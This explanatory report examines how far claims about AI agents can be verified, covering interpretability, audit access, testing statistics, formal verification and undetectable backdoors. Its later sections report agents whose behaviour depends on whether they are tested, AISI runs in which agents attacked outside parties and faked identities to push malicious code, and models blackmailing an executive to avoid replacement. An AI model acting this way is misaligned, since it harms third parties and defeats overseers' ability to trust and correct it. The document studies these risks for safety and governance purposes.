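# What can be verified about the internals of AI systems, and what that means for regulating AI agents

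## What verifying a claim about an AI agent means

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and memory so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. Agents write software, answer customers and operate web browsers, often without anyone approving each step. Governments and companies want assurances that people can control an agent and explain its decisions, and that it has no dangerous tendencies. An outsider can check some of these assurances today, but nobody can check the others, partly because of how the models are made.

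### Models, weights and agents

Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, piece by piece. It does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that use a very large set of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network's output better fits its training examples. When the network runs, it also computes intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from one input to the next. The model's internals are its weights and activations.

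A language model on its own only turns text into text. To make an agent, engineers add software that carries out the commands in the model's output, feeds the results back in and stores notes for later steps. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They counted a product as an agent only if it worked with little supervision, pursued a high-level goal through several steps, changed things in its environment and handled loosely specified tasks. In practice, the product had to make at least three tool calls without help and have permission to write to a computer.

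Programmers, for example, used to paste a fragment of code into a chat window and get a suggestion back. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding assistants such as Claude Code now search a whole codebase, draft a plan, edit many files and run the result on the user's own machine.

### Why nobody can read behaviour off the weights

Programmers write each line of an ordinary program for a purpose, which another programmer can usually work out. Nobody writes a neural network's capabilities this way. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Someone who holds the weights can therefore read every number in them without knowing what the numbers do.

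It is hard to explain a network by finding the job of each part, because the visible parts don't correspond to separate jobs. A single neuron, the smallest unit of the network, tends to respond to several unrelated things. So do attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. Whole layers are too coarse a unit. The methods a network learns can also be strange. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, which learned a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect. This was a success for the field, but the network was tiny, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of such work, describes the work as limited to toy models or small fragments of larger ones.

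Perhaps another AI model could read the weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image-classifying networks as plain text, about 125,000 numbers per network. The model had no tools and could not run the networks. Some of the arithmetic was impressive. The model estimated that one network had received about three training updates, and Ahmed had stopped it after three. It also found the pattern in the final layer that separates vehicles from animals in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

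The model did not reliably identify what the classes meant. When Ahmed reordered the ten output classes, the model still found the split, but every interpretation it gave of a pair of classes was wrong, which suggests that it had filled in the names from the dataset's usual order. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. When it was given scrambled weights, its best guess was still CIFAR-10, at 45% confidence.

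These are exploratory results, mostly from single runs of one model. Ahmed does not claim to refute a more favourable report by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra named the game that a small network had learned to play. Ahmed reports that even in that work, GPT-6 Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to pander to its user's opinions), but could once it had their attention patterns, which exist only when a network runs. Scale is another reason for caution, since Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, put frontier-class models at 405 billion weights and more, over three million times the size of Ahmed's networks.

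### What counts as verification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. It uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or characterises a system. For example, scoring an agent on a coding test is evaluation, while confirming a developer's claim that its agent scores 80% is verification. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party and may include both.

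This leaves open what counts as confirming a claim. For AI models, a stricter definition works better, in which verifying a claim means checking it by a method that has a known error rate and that an independent party can repeat. Repeatability alone isn't enough, because a detector of hidden objectives that returned "none found" for every model would give perfectly repeatable results. A safety claim can be true and still have what Seth and Sankarapu call "fragile assurance", which means that no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or that the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

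An explanation falls short of verification because it can be clear, plausible and wrong. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that when people ask language models to justify their decisions, the justifications tend not to match the reasoning that produced them. (The same goes for the chain of thought, the text a model writes as working before it answers or acts: it is evidence about the computation, of a quality that someone has to establish.)

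Documentation records what a developer did and found, but someone must still check it against the system. Developers often publish little to check. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents they studied and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four products had a safety document, known as a system card, about the agent itself rather than its underlying model.

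A developer making a statement about its own system knows that system better than anyone else, but also has the most to lose from a bad result. As Brundage and colleagues observe, outsiders seldom learn the exact conditions of a company's test. They also seldom learn whether the company softened or withheld an unfavourable finding. Developers' statements are still useful because they give a verifier something definite to test.

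### A coding agent and six claims about it

Suppose a company uses an agent to change its software. The agent searches the code, edits files, runs tests and submits its changes. The company hears six claims about the agent.

| | Claim | What it concerns | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent cannot reach the payment system | Surrounding system | Absence |
| 2 | A log records every action | Surrounding system | Presence, without exception |
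| 3 | The agent completes a stated share of tasks | Capability | Presence |
| 4 | It causes serious harm in fewer than one task in 100,000 | Tendency | Absence above a stated rate |
| 5 | Its stated reasons are the ones that moved it | Internal process | Presence |
| 6 | It has no objective it hides | Internal objective | Absence |

Words like "objective" and "hides" are shorthand for what a computation does, and imply nothing about human-like intention.

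A capability is something the agent can do, and a tendency is what it does under given conditions and how often. For example, an agent may be able to delete a customer database and do so once in 10,000 tasks. An internal objective is the outcome that the model's computation steers towards, which may or may not explain the deletions. The surrounding system consists of the permissions, network connections and logs that people have built around the model. If the agent's account has no permission to delete anything, the agent can't delete the database, whatever the model's objective is.

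How hard a claim is to verify depends as much on its form as on its subject. To show that an agent can do something, a tester needs to observe it doing so under fair conditions. An absence claim, which states that a system lacks some property, is much harder to support by testing. Casper and colleagues point out that a tester who can only send inputs can show that failures exist by finding them, but no finite number of queries guarantees their absence without further assumptions.

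The problem is worse for hidden properties. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model concealing an objective during tests leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it. If the concealment is good enough, running more tests won't distinguish the two.

Some absence claims can be checked. Claim 1 is probably among the easiest of the six to check, because engineers built the connections to the payment system and can list and block them. They have to find every route, though. If the payment system later runs code the agent has edited, blocking the agent's network connection is not enough. Engineers have no such list for claim 6, because nobody put the model's objectives there by hand.

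One objection is that good behavioural tests can support a bound on risk when set out in a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), and that regulators of aircraft and medical devices work with such bounds. Seth and Sankarapu accept this for narrow capabilities, bias and specified kinds of robustness. They reject it for hidden objectives and deception, partly because engineers know far more about how aircraft fail than about how AI systems fail, and because physics limits the conditions an aircraft meets. Their reply is persuasive for claim 6 but less so for claim 4, which is about a rate, because tests can estimate rates. How well they can do so for claim 4 depends on how rare the event is and how closely the test tasks resemble the real ones.

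Recent laws and official commitments call for evidence on matters close to claim 6, as well as on matters that are easier to verify. The verification gap is the difference between what a rule requires someone to show and what an independent party can check.

### What the verifier may see

How much anyone can check also depends on access. Casper and colleagues distinguish these kinds:

- Black-box access: the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, and nothing else.
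- Grey-box access: the auditor also gets some internal information, such as certain activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access: the auditor can examine weights and activations, run experiments on them, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further to see whether dormant abilities surface.
- Outside-the-box access: the auditor gets information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

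In a variant called de facto white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. This is meant to address developers' worry that the weights could be stolen.

Access to documents about an AI system, called outside-the-box access, is separate from access to the model itself. An auditor with every document but no access to the model cannot run any tests, and one with the full weights may know nothing about the training data. A thorough audit therefore combines outside-the-box access with some form of access to the model. Seth and Sankarapu instead rank documents between black-box and grey-box access on a single scale, which they credit to Casper and colleagues, although the original scale has no level for documents.

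*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists advantages it has over stronger forms of access: it works on any kind of model, carries less risk, and yields results faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The last advantage holds for the inputs the auditor tried, but weakens if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

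For the coding agent, an auditor can check claim 3 with only black-box access, provided the auditor chooses the tasks. Checking claims 1 and 2 requires the permission settings and the logging code, but little information about the model's internals. Claims 5 and 6 are about those internals, so an auditor would naturally ask for white-box access, though it is not enough to determine whether they are true.

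Casper and colleagues use sycophancy to illustrate what examining a model's internals could add. Suppose a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, cannot predict whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. That would be better evidence that the model will not pander to the user's politics than any number of sample conversations. But the probe might also fail because the activations encode the information in a form it cannot detect, so its error rate would need to be measured too.

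### What agents add to the difficulty

Most of this would also apply to a chatbot, but an agent acts many times in a row, and each action changes the starting point for the next. Zhu and colleagues warn that small errors early in a plan can spread through the steps that depend on them. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, it would finish a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why testing single steps provides little evidence about claim 3 or claim 4.

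An agent's tools bring in material that no tester chose. In 2025 security researchers found that hostile text on a web page could work as a command to Perplexity's browser agent, Comet. A coding agent that consults outside documentation is exposed to similar attacks. Memory raises a related problem, because two copies of an agent with identical weights can behave differently after a month of different work. A test that starts with an empty memory does not test either copy in its current state.

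When several agents share a job, some claims become ambiguous. If one agent plans a change, a second edits the files and a third approves the result, claim 5 has to specify which agent's stated reasons it covers. Auditing each agent alone would also miss harm that arises from how they work together.

Nearly all the products in Staufer and colleagues' index run on models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, and nine let the customer choose among providers. Evaluators can therefore focus on a handful of models, but they need access from each supplier separately. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of Breeze, its tool for building business agents, and the customer cannot inspect the model. In the coding example, the customer may control the permissions behind claim 1, but only the model's developer can give access to the weights for claim 6, and claim 4 depends on every party's part of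 the system.

These parts also change, sometimes without the customer's knowledge. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would tie every finding to a stated version, set of tools, operating environment and use. An update would require a fresh review, and findings would not automatically transfer to another customer or workflow. By that standard, none of the six claims is complete yet. "The agent cannot reach the payment system" can be checked once it specifies the model version, the tools, the account the agent runs under and the date.

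## What mathematics shows about testing and proof

Claim 4 is that the coding agent causes serious harm in fewer than one task in 100,000. Elementary probability gives the amount of testing needed to support it.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose the agent causes serious harm in a fraction p of tasks, and that the tasks are independent of one another. The chance of n tasks in a row without harm is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean runs can ask how large p could be before such a record became implausible. With the usual threshold of 5%, the answer is the p that solves

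(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, is about 3/n.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

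Ten thousand clean runs are compatible with a rate of 300 harmful tasks in a million, and claim 4 allows fewer than ten. Supporting claim 4 takes about 300,000 clean runs. If each task lasted ten minutes, that would take one agent almost six years, or a hundred copies three weeks. A large developer could afford this, but the test works only if someone can reliably recognise serious harm in every run.

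The 95% describes the test method. An agent whose true rate was exactly one harmful task in 100,000 would have a 5% chance of completing 300,000 runs without harm and wrongly passing. The test wrongly fails good agents much more often. An agent twice as safe as the limit, with one harmful task in 200,000, would pass only about 22% of the time. A tester can decide in advance to allow one harmful run, but the test then needs about 474,000 runs for the same 95% confidence.

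All of this assumes that the test tasks are independent draws from the tasks the agent will do in use. Running 1,000 different tasks 300 times each gives 300,000 runs and a lot of information about those tasks, but much less about other tasks, for which the relevant sample size is closer to 1,000.

Long tasks require very high reliability at each step. On the same assumptions as the earlier 100-step example, even 99.9% reliability per step gives only about a 37% chance of finishing 1,000 steps without error. For tasks of that length, serious harm can occur in only about one step in 100 million under claim 4. Testing steps separately doesn't reduce the amount of testing, because it would take 300 million steps without serious harm, as many as in 300,000 whole tasks.

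### A model that behaves well only when tested

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version of the argument that a concealed objective can leave no trace in test results. It has four premises:

1. The testers observe a finite set of interactions.
2. They see only what the model does, and nothing of its internals.
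3. Something in the model's input differs between tests and real use, and the model's behaviour can depend on it.
4. The models that training could have produced include one that behaves well whenever this cue points to a test, and badly at other times.

Testers would be just as likely to collect any given record from that conditional model as from one that always behaves well, so no rule for reading the records can separate the two. If a tester initially thought the well-behaved model 99 times as likely as the conditional one, a million clean tests would leave the ratio at 99 to 1. The tests would still have ruled out many models that misbehave openly, and Santos-Grueiro states that behavioural tests remain informative about the conditions they cover.

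The argument shows that such a model is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. To show that one can exist in practice, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour diverged when the prompt only implied one. Ordinary supervised training was enough to produce this difference. The result doesn't depend on anything like intent, since a model that had overfitted to the style of test questions would produce the same test results.

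The premise about cues is the easiest to attack. Santos-Grueiro counts a model as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal that correlates with testing, however weakly. But a weak signal would not produce identical records. A model that misbehaved whenever a test seemed unlikely would sometimes be wrong, and testers would then have something to find. To leave a perfectly clean record, the model needs some cue that reliably rules a test out. (Whether current models can tell tests from real use is an empirical matter, and researchers have measured it.)

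If testers copy real use exactly, there is no such cue and the third premise fails. The 3/n limit then applies again, even to a model with a hidden objective. Testing can therefore support claim 4, but not claim 6, that the agent has no hidden objective. For example, an agent that acts on a hidden objective in one task in ten million would satisfy claim 4 but not claim 6, and it would pass 300,000 perfectly realistic tests about 97% of the time.

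If testers can examine the model's weights and activations, the second premise fails instead, because two models that respond differently to some inputs must differ somewhere inside. This proof of impossibility then no longer applies, but testers would still need a method of finding the difference that has a known error rate.

### What a proof about a network covers

Testing samples individual inputs, whereas formal verification tries to cover a whole region of inputs. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) define the problem as proving that ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X, where f is a network, X is a set of permitted inputs and ψ is a property of the output. Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that a classifier still labels a photograph correctly when every pixel changes by up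 to some small amount.

The simplest method passes ranges of numbers through the network, layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds y₁ and y₂. The true result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The range method finds that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, but it treats them as unrelated, so it gives a final range of −4 to 4. This range is sound, meaning it contains every possible output, but it is too wide. If the property required an output below 3, the verifier would have to return "unknown" even though the property holds. Better methods track how the quantities depend on the original inputs and give narrower ranges.

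Given unlimited time, a complete verifier can always determine whether a property holds, by dividing the problem into cases. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and once a case fixes the state of every unit, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the number of cases can double with each unit. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

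Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a verifier that puts off these divisions for as long as possible, and tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The verifier still takes exponential time in the worst case. *Reluplex* is also the usual source for the result that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is quick to check once someone has it, but no known algorithm always finds one, or rules one out, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists. The NP-completeness proof shows that a ReLU network can encode any logic puzzle of a type called 3-SAT, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve all those puzzles quickly, which no known algorithm does. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021)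 identified and repaired flaws in the original proof, and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single layer.

NP-completeness is about the worst case, and verifiers do well on many networks of practical interest. In the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. However, these networks are small by the standards of language models:

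- The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 weights and five inputs each.
- Two image classifiers use the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They have 68,000 to 76,000 weights, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.
- The largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million weights. It accounts for 18 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change.

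VGG16 was also the largest network in the previous year's competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A language model with 405 billion weights is about 3,000 times larger. Part of the obstacle is engineering, because standard tools need the network's matrices to fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks by dividing the weights between two processors, which helps but is far from enough to close the gap.

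Even for small networks, a proof is often unavailable because the property is false or the verifier runs out of time. One image classifier in the 2026 competition, trained to be easy to certify, classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. A verifier could prove that small pixel changes would not alter the classification for only 66% of the images, and for another 6.6% it reached no result within 1,000 seconds.

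Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or omitted a counterexample. The winner did so once, and an early prototype did so 955 times. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Why "harmless" is hard to prove

If size were not a problem, formal verification would still need someone to write down X and ψ. This is easy for pixels and possible for an aircraft controller, whose inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. For claim 6, nobody knows how to write ψ. Even "serious harm" in claim 4 depends on what happens after the agent acts. The same command to delete a file can be routine in one codebase and disastrous in another.

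Language adds a difficulty because sentences with the same meaning don't form a neat region. One set of problems in the competition, safeNLP, deals with detecting when a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and with medical questions to chatbots. A separate language model turns each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of numbers. The task is to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 weights, correctly labels every point in a box drawn around those lists. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or paraphrases that fall outside the box.

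A different approach works on full-sized language models, but only for one prompt at a time. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt has some property. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so its possible responses form a tree. The method explores the most probable branches first and passes each finished response to an automatic checker. If the responses that pass have a total probability of 90%, those that fail have 2%, and the remaining 8% is unexplored, the probability of an acceptable response must be between 90% and 98%. Further exploration can only narrow this range.

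Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, to test for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. The method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as one based on sampling responses, while running the model fewer times. This is progress on scale, and it reaches rare responses that sampling would probably miss.

But the guarantee is only about the checker's verdict, and the checker may be a simple text match or another AI model. Wadhwa and colleagues say that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. They also have to sample prompts to draw conclusions about prompts in general, so those conclusions are statistical, as in testing, and assume that the sample resembles real use. Guarantees are even harder to obtain for agents, because their tools bring in unpredictable text.

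### Rice's theorem and finite networks

Some writers argue that verification is impossible in principle, citing Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem, as stated in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), is that any nontrivial extensional property of Turing machines is undecidable. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A property is extensional if it depends only on what a program computes, not how, and nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never outputs a harmful instruction" would be both, if someone could define it. A property is undecidable if no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

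*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy some required standard. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also relies on the theorem. The mathematics is sound for arbitrary programs, but for two reasons it does not show that nobody can verify a particular model.

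The theorem is about a procedure that must work for all programs. It leaves open whether someone can settle the question for one program, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also notes. Programmers regularly prove things about individual programs.

The other is that a deployed network has finite memory. Its weights are fixed, its numerical precision and input length are limited, and it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text. In principle, a tester could run it on every possible input and check the results. For a model that accepts 1,000 pieces of text from a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 10^5000 inputs, far too many to run. But the obstacle is the amount of computation, which better methods can reduce. For a fixed network, NP-completeness is therefore much more relevant than Rice's theorem.

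The theorem comes somewhat closer to applying to agents, because they can run in a loop and store notes outside the model. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* proves a version of it for machines built from recurrent networks, which take their own earlier results as input. A similar result would probably hold for an idealised agent with unlimited time and storage. But a real agent has limited steps and storage, and its operator can lower both limits. Melo and colleagues recommend requiring AI systems to halt after finitely many steps and building them from components already proved to be aligned, instead of trying to check arbitrary models afterwards.

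### Backdoors that survive full access to the weights

Cryptography provides a stronger impossibility result, which does apply to fixed networks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company dishonestly plants a backdoor. With a secret key, it can change any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on typical applications, but this doesn't show how the classifier treats inputs that hardly ever occur.

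"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two theorems about such backdoors, under different assumptions. One applies to any classifier, when the auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, as most online commerce already assumes, a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored version of the classifier, and no one without the trainer's secret key can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original.

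For an auditor with white-box access, the theorem covers two training methods, both for simple networks that learn on top of randomly chosen features. The auditor receives the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. Under standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. An efficient detector that raised a false alarm on 5% of honestly trained networks would catch only about 5% of backdoored ones.

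This limits formal verification too. The trainer can use the key to find a small change to any input that flips the classifier's answer, so a sound verifier can never certify the backdoored network as robust. If the verifier is also efficient, it can almost never certify the honestly trained network either, because that would distinguish it from the backdoored one. The theorem doesn't rule out a complete verifier that finds the problem in exponential time.

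These theorems refute the general claim that full access to a model's weights is always enough to find whatever is in it, but they don't show that hidden objectives in language models are undetectable. They assume a trainer who intends to deceive and has the skill to do it, and they don't cover accidental faults. The white-box theorem has not been extended here to the way companies train language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular training methods as an open question. They also expect that backdoors planted by tampering with training data would probably be detectable, and the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) suggests the same.

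The auditor can also try to prevent or disable a backdoor without detecting it. If the trainer has to prove that it ran the agreed training procedure, with random numbers it could not choose, it cannot plant these white-box backdoors. Such proofs currently take far more computation than the training itself. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the trainer's changes are. A little further training may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that their black-box backdoors can survive it.

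### Several explanations for one network

Even if nobody has hidden anything and a researcher has full access to a network, the researcher's explanation of how it works may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for a good explanation pick out a single explanation, a property statisticians call identifiability.

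They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler logical operations. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately, and combine the results. The network was small enough for the researchers to search for explanations systematically, in two ways:

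- They looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR correctly with everything else removed. There were 85 perfect circuits. They then assigned a logical operation to each neuron in a circuit, consistently with its activations, and found about 536 valid assignments per circuit on average, or over 45,000 explanations in total.
- They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they changed a value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

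Most of these explanations of what the network does inside are incompatible with one another, yet each gets a perfect score. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might be different. The number of explanations fell as they trained a network on more tasks at once, up to four, and language models have many more tasks to share among their neurons. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the claim that the problem disappears at scale needs an argument to support it.

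A more fundamental reply is that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make identical predictions. If an engineer can use an explanation to predict what a network will do and to change it reliably, a rival explanation may not matter. This reply is persuasive for engineering, but less persuasive for claim 5, that the agent acted for the reasons it stated. If one explanation of the network agrees with the stated reasons and an equally good one contradicts them, the auditor has not verified the claim.

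Stricter standards might reduce the number of rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a network with two parallel pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. A circuit containing either pathway alone passes the usual test. If the test also intervenes on individual components, only one explanation passes in that case, but the measures researchers currently use still allow several in others. Causal abstraction is another possible standard, and it requires an explanation to respond to interventions as the network does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats this as necessary but not sufficient for a valid explanation, and objects that it makes validity all-or-nothing when real explanations are often partly right.

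*Position* (2026) proposes a more modest remedy, which is that researchers disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. One of its examples is a well-known study that traced how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, identifies which person in a sentence receives something. The researchers intervened on ten attention heads but did not state the assumption that the circuit they found accounted for every causal pathway. That assumption matters a great deal for claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective, because the objective could act through a pathway that the explanation leaves out.

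An auditor may be able to avoid the problem for claim 6 by using a detector instead of a full explanation. Researchers can estimate the detector's error rates by planting hidden objectives in many models and counting how often it finds them, and how often it raises a false alarm on models without one. They can do this without deciding which explanation of any network is correct. The estimates would apply only to models and objectives similar to those tested.

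## What tests of behaviour and written reasoning show

Most of what outsiders know about AI agents comes from giving them tasks and recording what they do. Evaluators also read the chain of thought, if the developer lets them.

### How an agent evaluation is built

An agent evaluation needs a task, an environment, tools for acting in that environment, and a rule for scoring the result. Evaluators also have to decide how strongly to draw out the behaviour they are testing for, which they call elicitation. To measure a capability, they try to get the model's best performance, for example by letting it reason at length and switching off filters that block dangerous requests. Strong elicitation is more likely to mislead when they want to measure a tendency, because a prompt that invites misbehaviour may produce behaviour that would never have occurred without it.

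*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company tends to sabotage safety research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the evaluation. A second model, the evaluator, wrote the user's messages and invented the results of every tool call. To make the simulation convincing, the researchers inspected the traffic of Anthropic's Claude Code and copied its tools. They varied the purpose of the research, the activity, whether the research would alter the tested model, and whether a user was present. A language model then graded each run for sabotage.

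The evaluator could also rewind a conversation and try a different approach, which it often did when the tested model refused or mentioned being tested. If a model mentions a test on the first attempt but not on the second, it is unclear whether to count the run as showing evaluation awareness. AISI therefore reported separate figures for the last attempt, any attempt and the average over all attempts.

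Small choices in the set-up affected what the models did. One line told the evaluator to look for misalignment, and in response the evaluator sometimes made harmless tasks sound suspicious. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, and models sometimes refused the altered task. When AISI removed the line, refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5.

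### Tests can show that a behaviour exists

In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with seven models, on simulated computer networks. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten of these runs, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

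| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, then created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

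One such run is enough to establish the presence claim that an agent built on Mythos 5 can attack strangers during a task without being instructed to. Other people could also check parts of what happened. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service.

The rate of unsanctioned actions is much harder to interpret. Mythos 5 took them in about one run in five, but AISI had misconfigured some of the prompts, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that the challenge had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used. AISI cautions that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

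AISI also nearly missed the attacks. It discovered them because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation itself had no live monitoring for such actions. A test can show that a behaviour is present only if a person or software can detect it.

In an earlier and better-known experiment, reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. When the model's assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

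The usual objection is that the scenario was contrived. It placed the threat and the means of blackmail side by side and closed off most other responses, so a model might have treated it as a story that called for blackmail. This is a good reason not to use 96% to forecast what office agents will do, but it doesn't refute the claim that these models produce blackmail under those conditions. Lynch and colleagues said they knew of no such case in real use. AISI's runs are harder to dismiss because nobody designed them to tempt an agent into deceiving anyone, although their conditions were unusually permissive.

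### Replaying an incident under controlled conditions

Once a behaviour appears, researchers can vary the circumstances to see what it depends on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the agent from the moment before it submitted the malicious code, this time with simulated tools. Agents on long tasks regularly replace their full history with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

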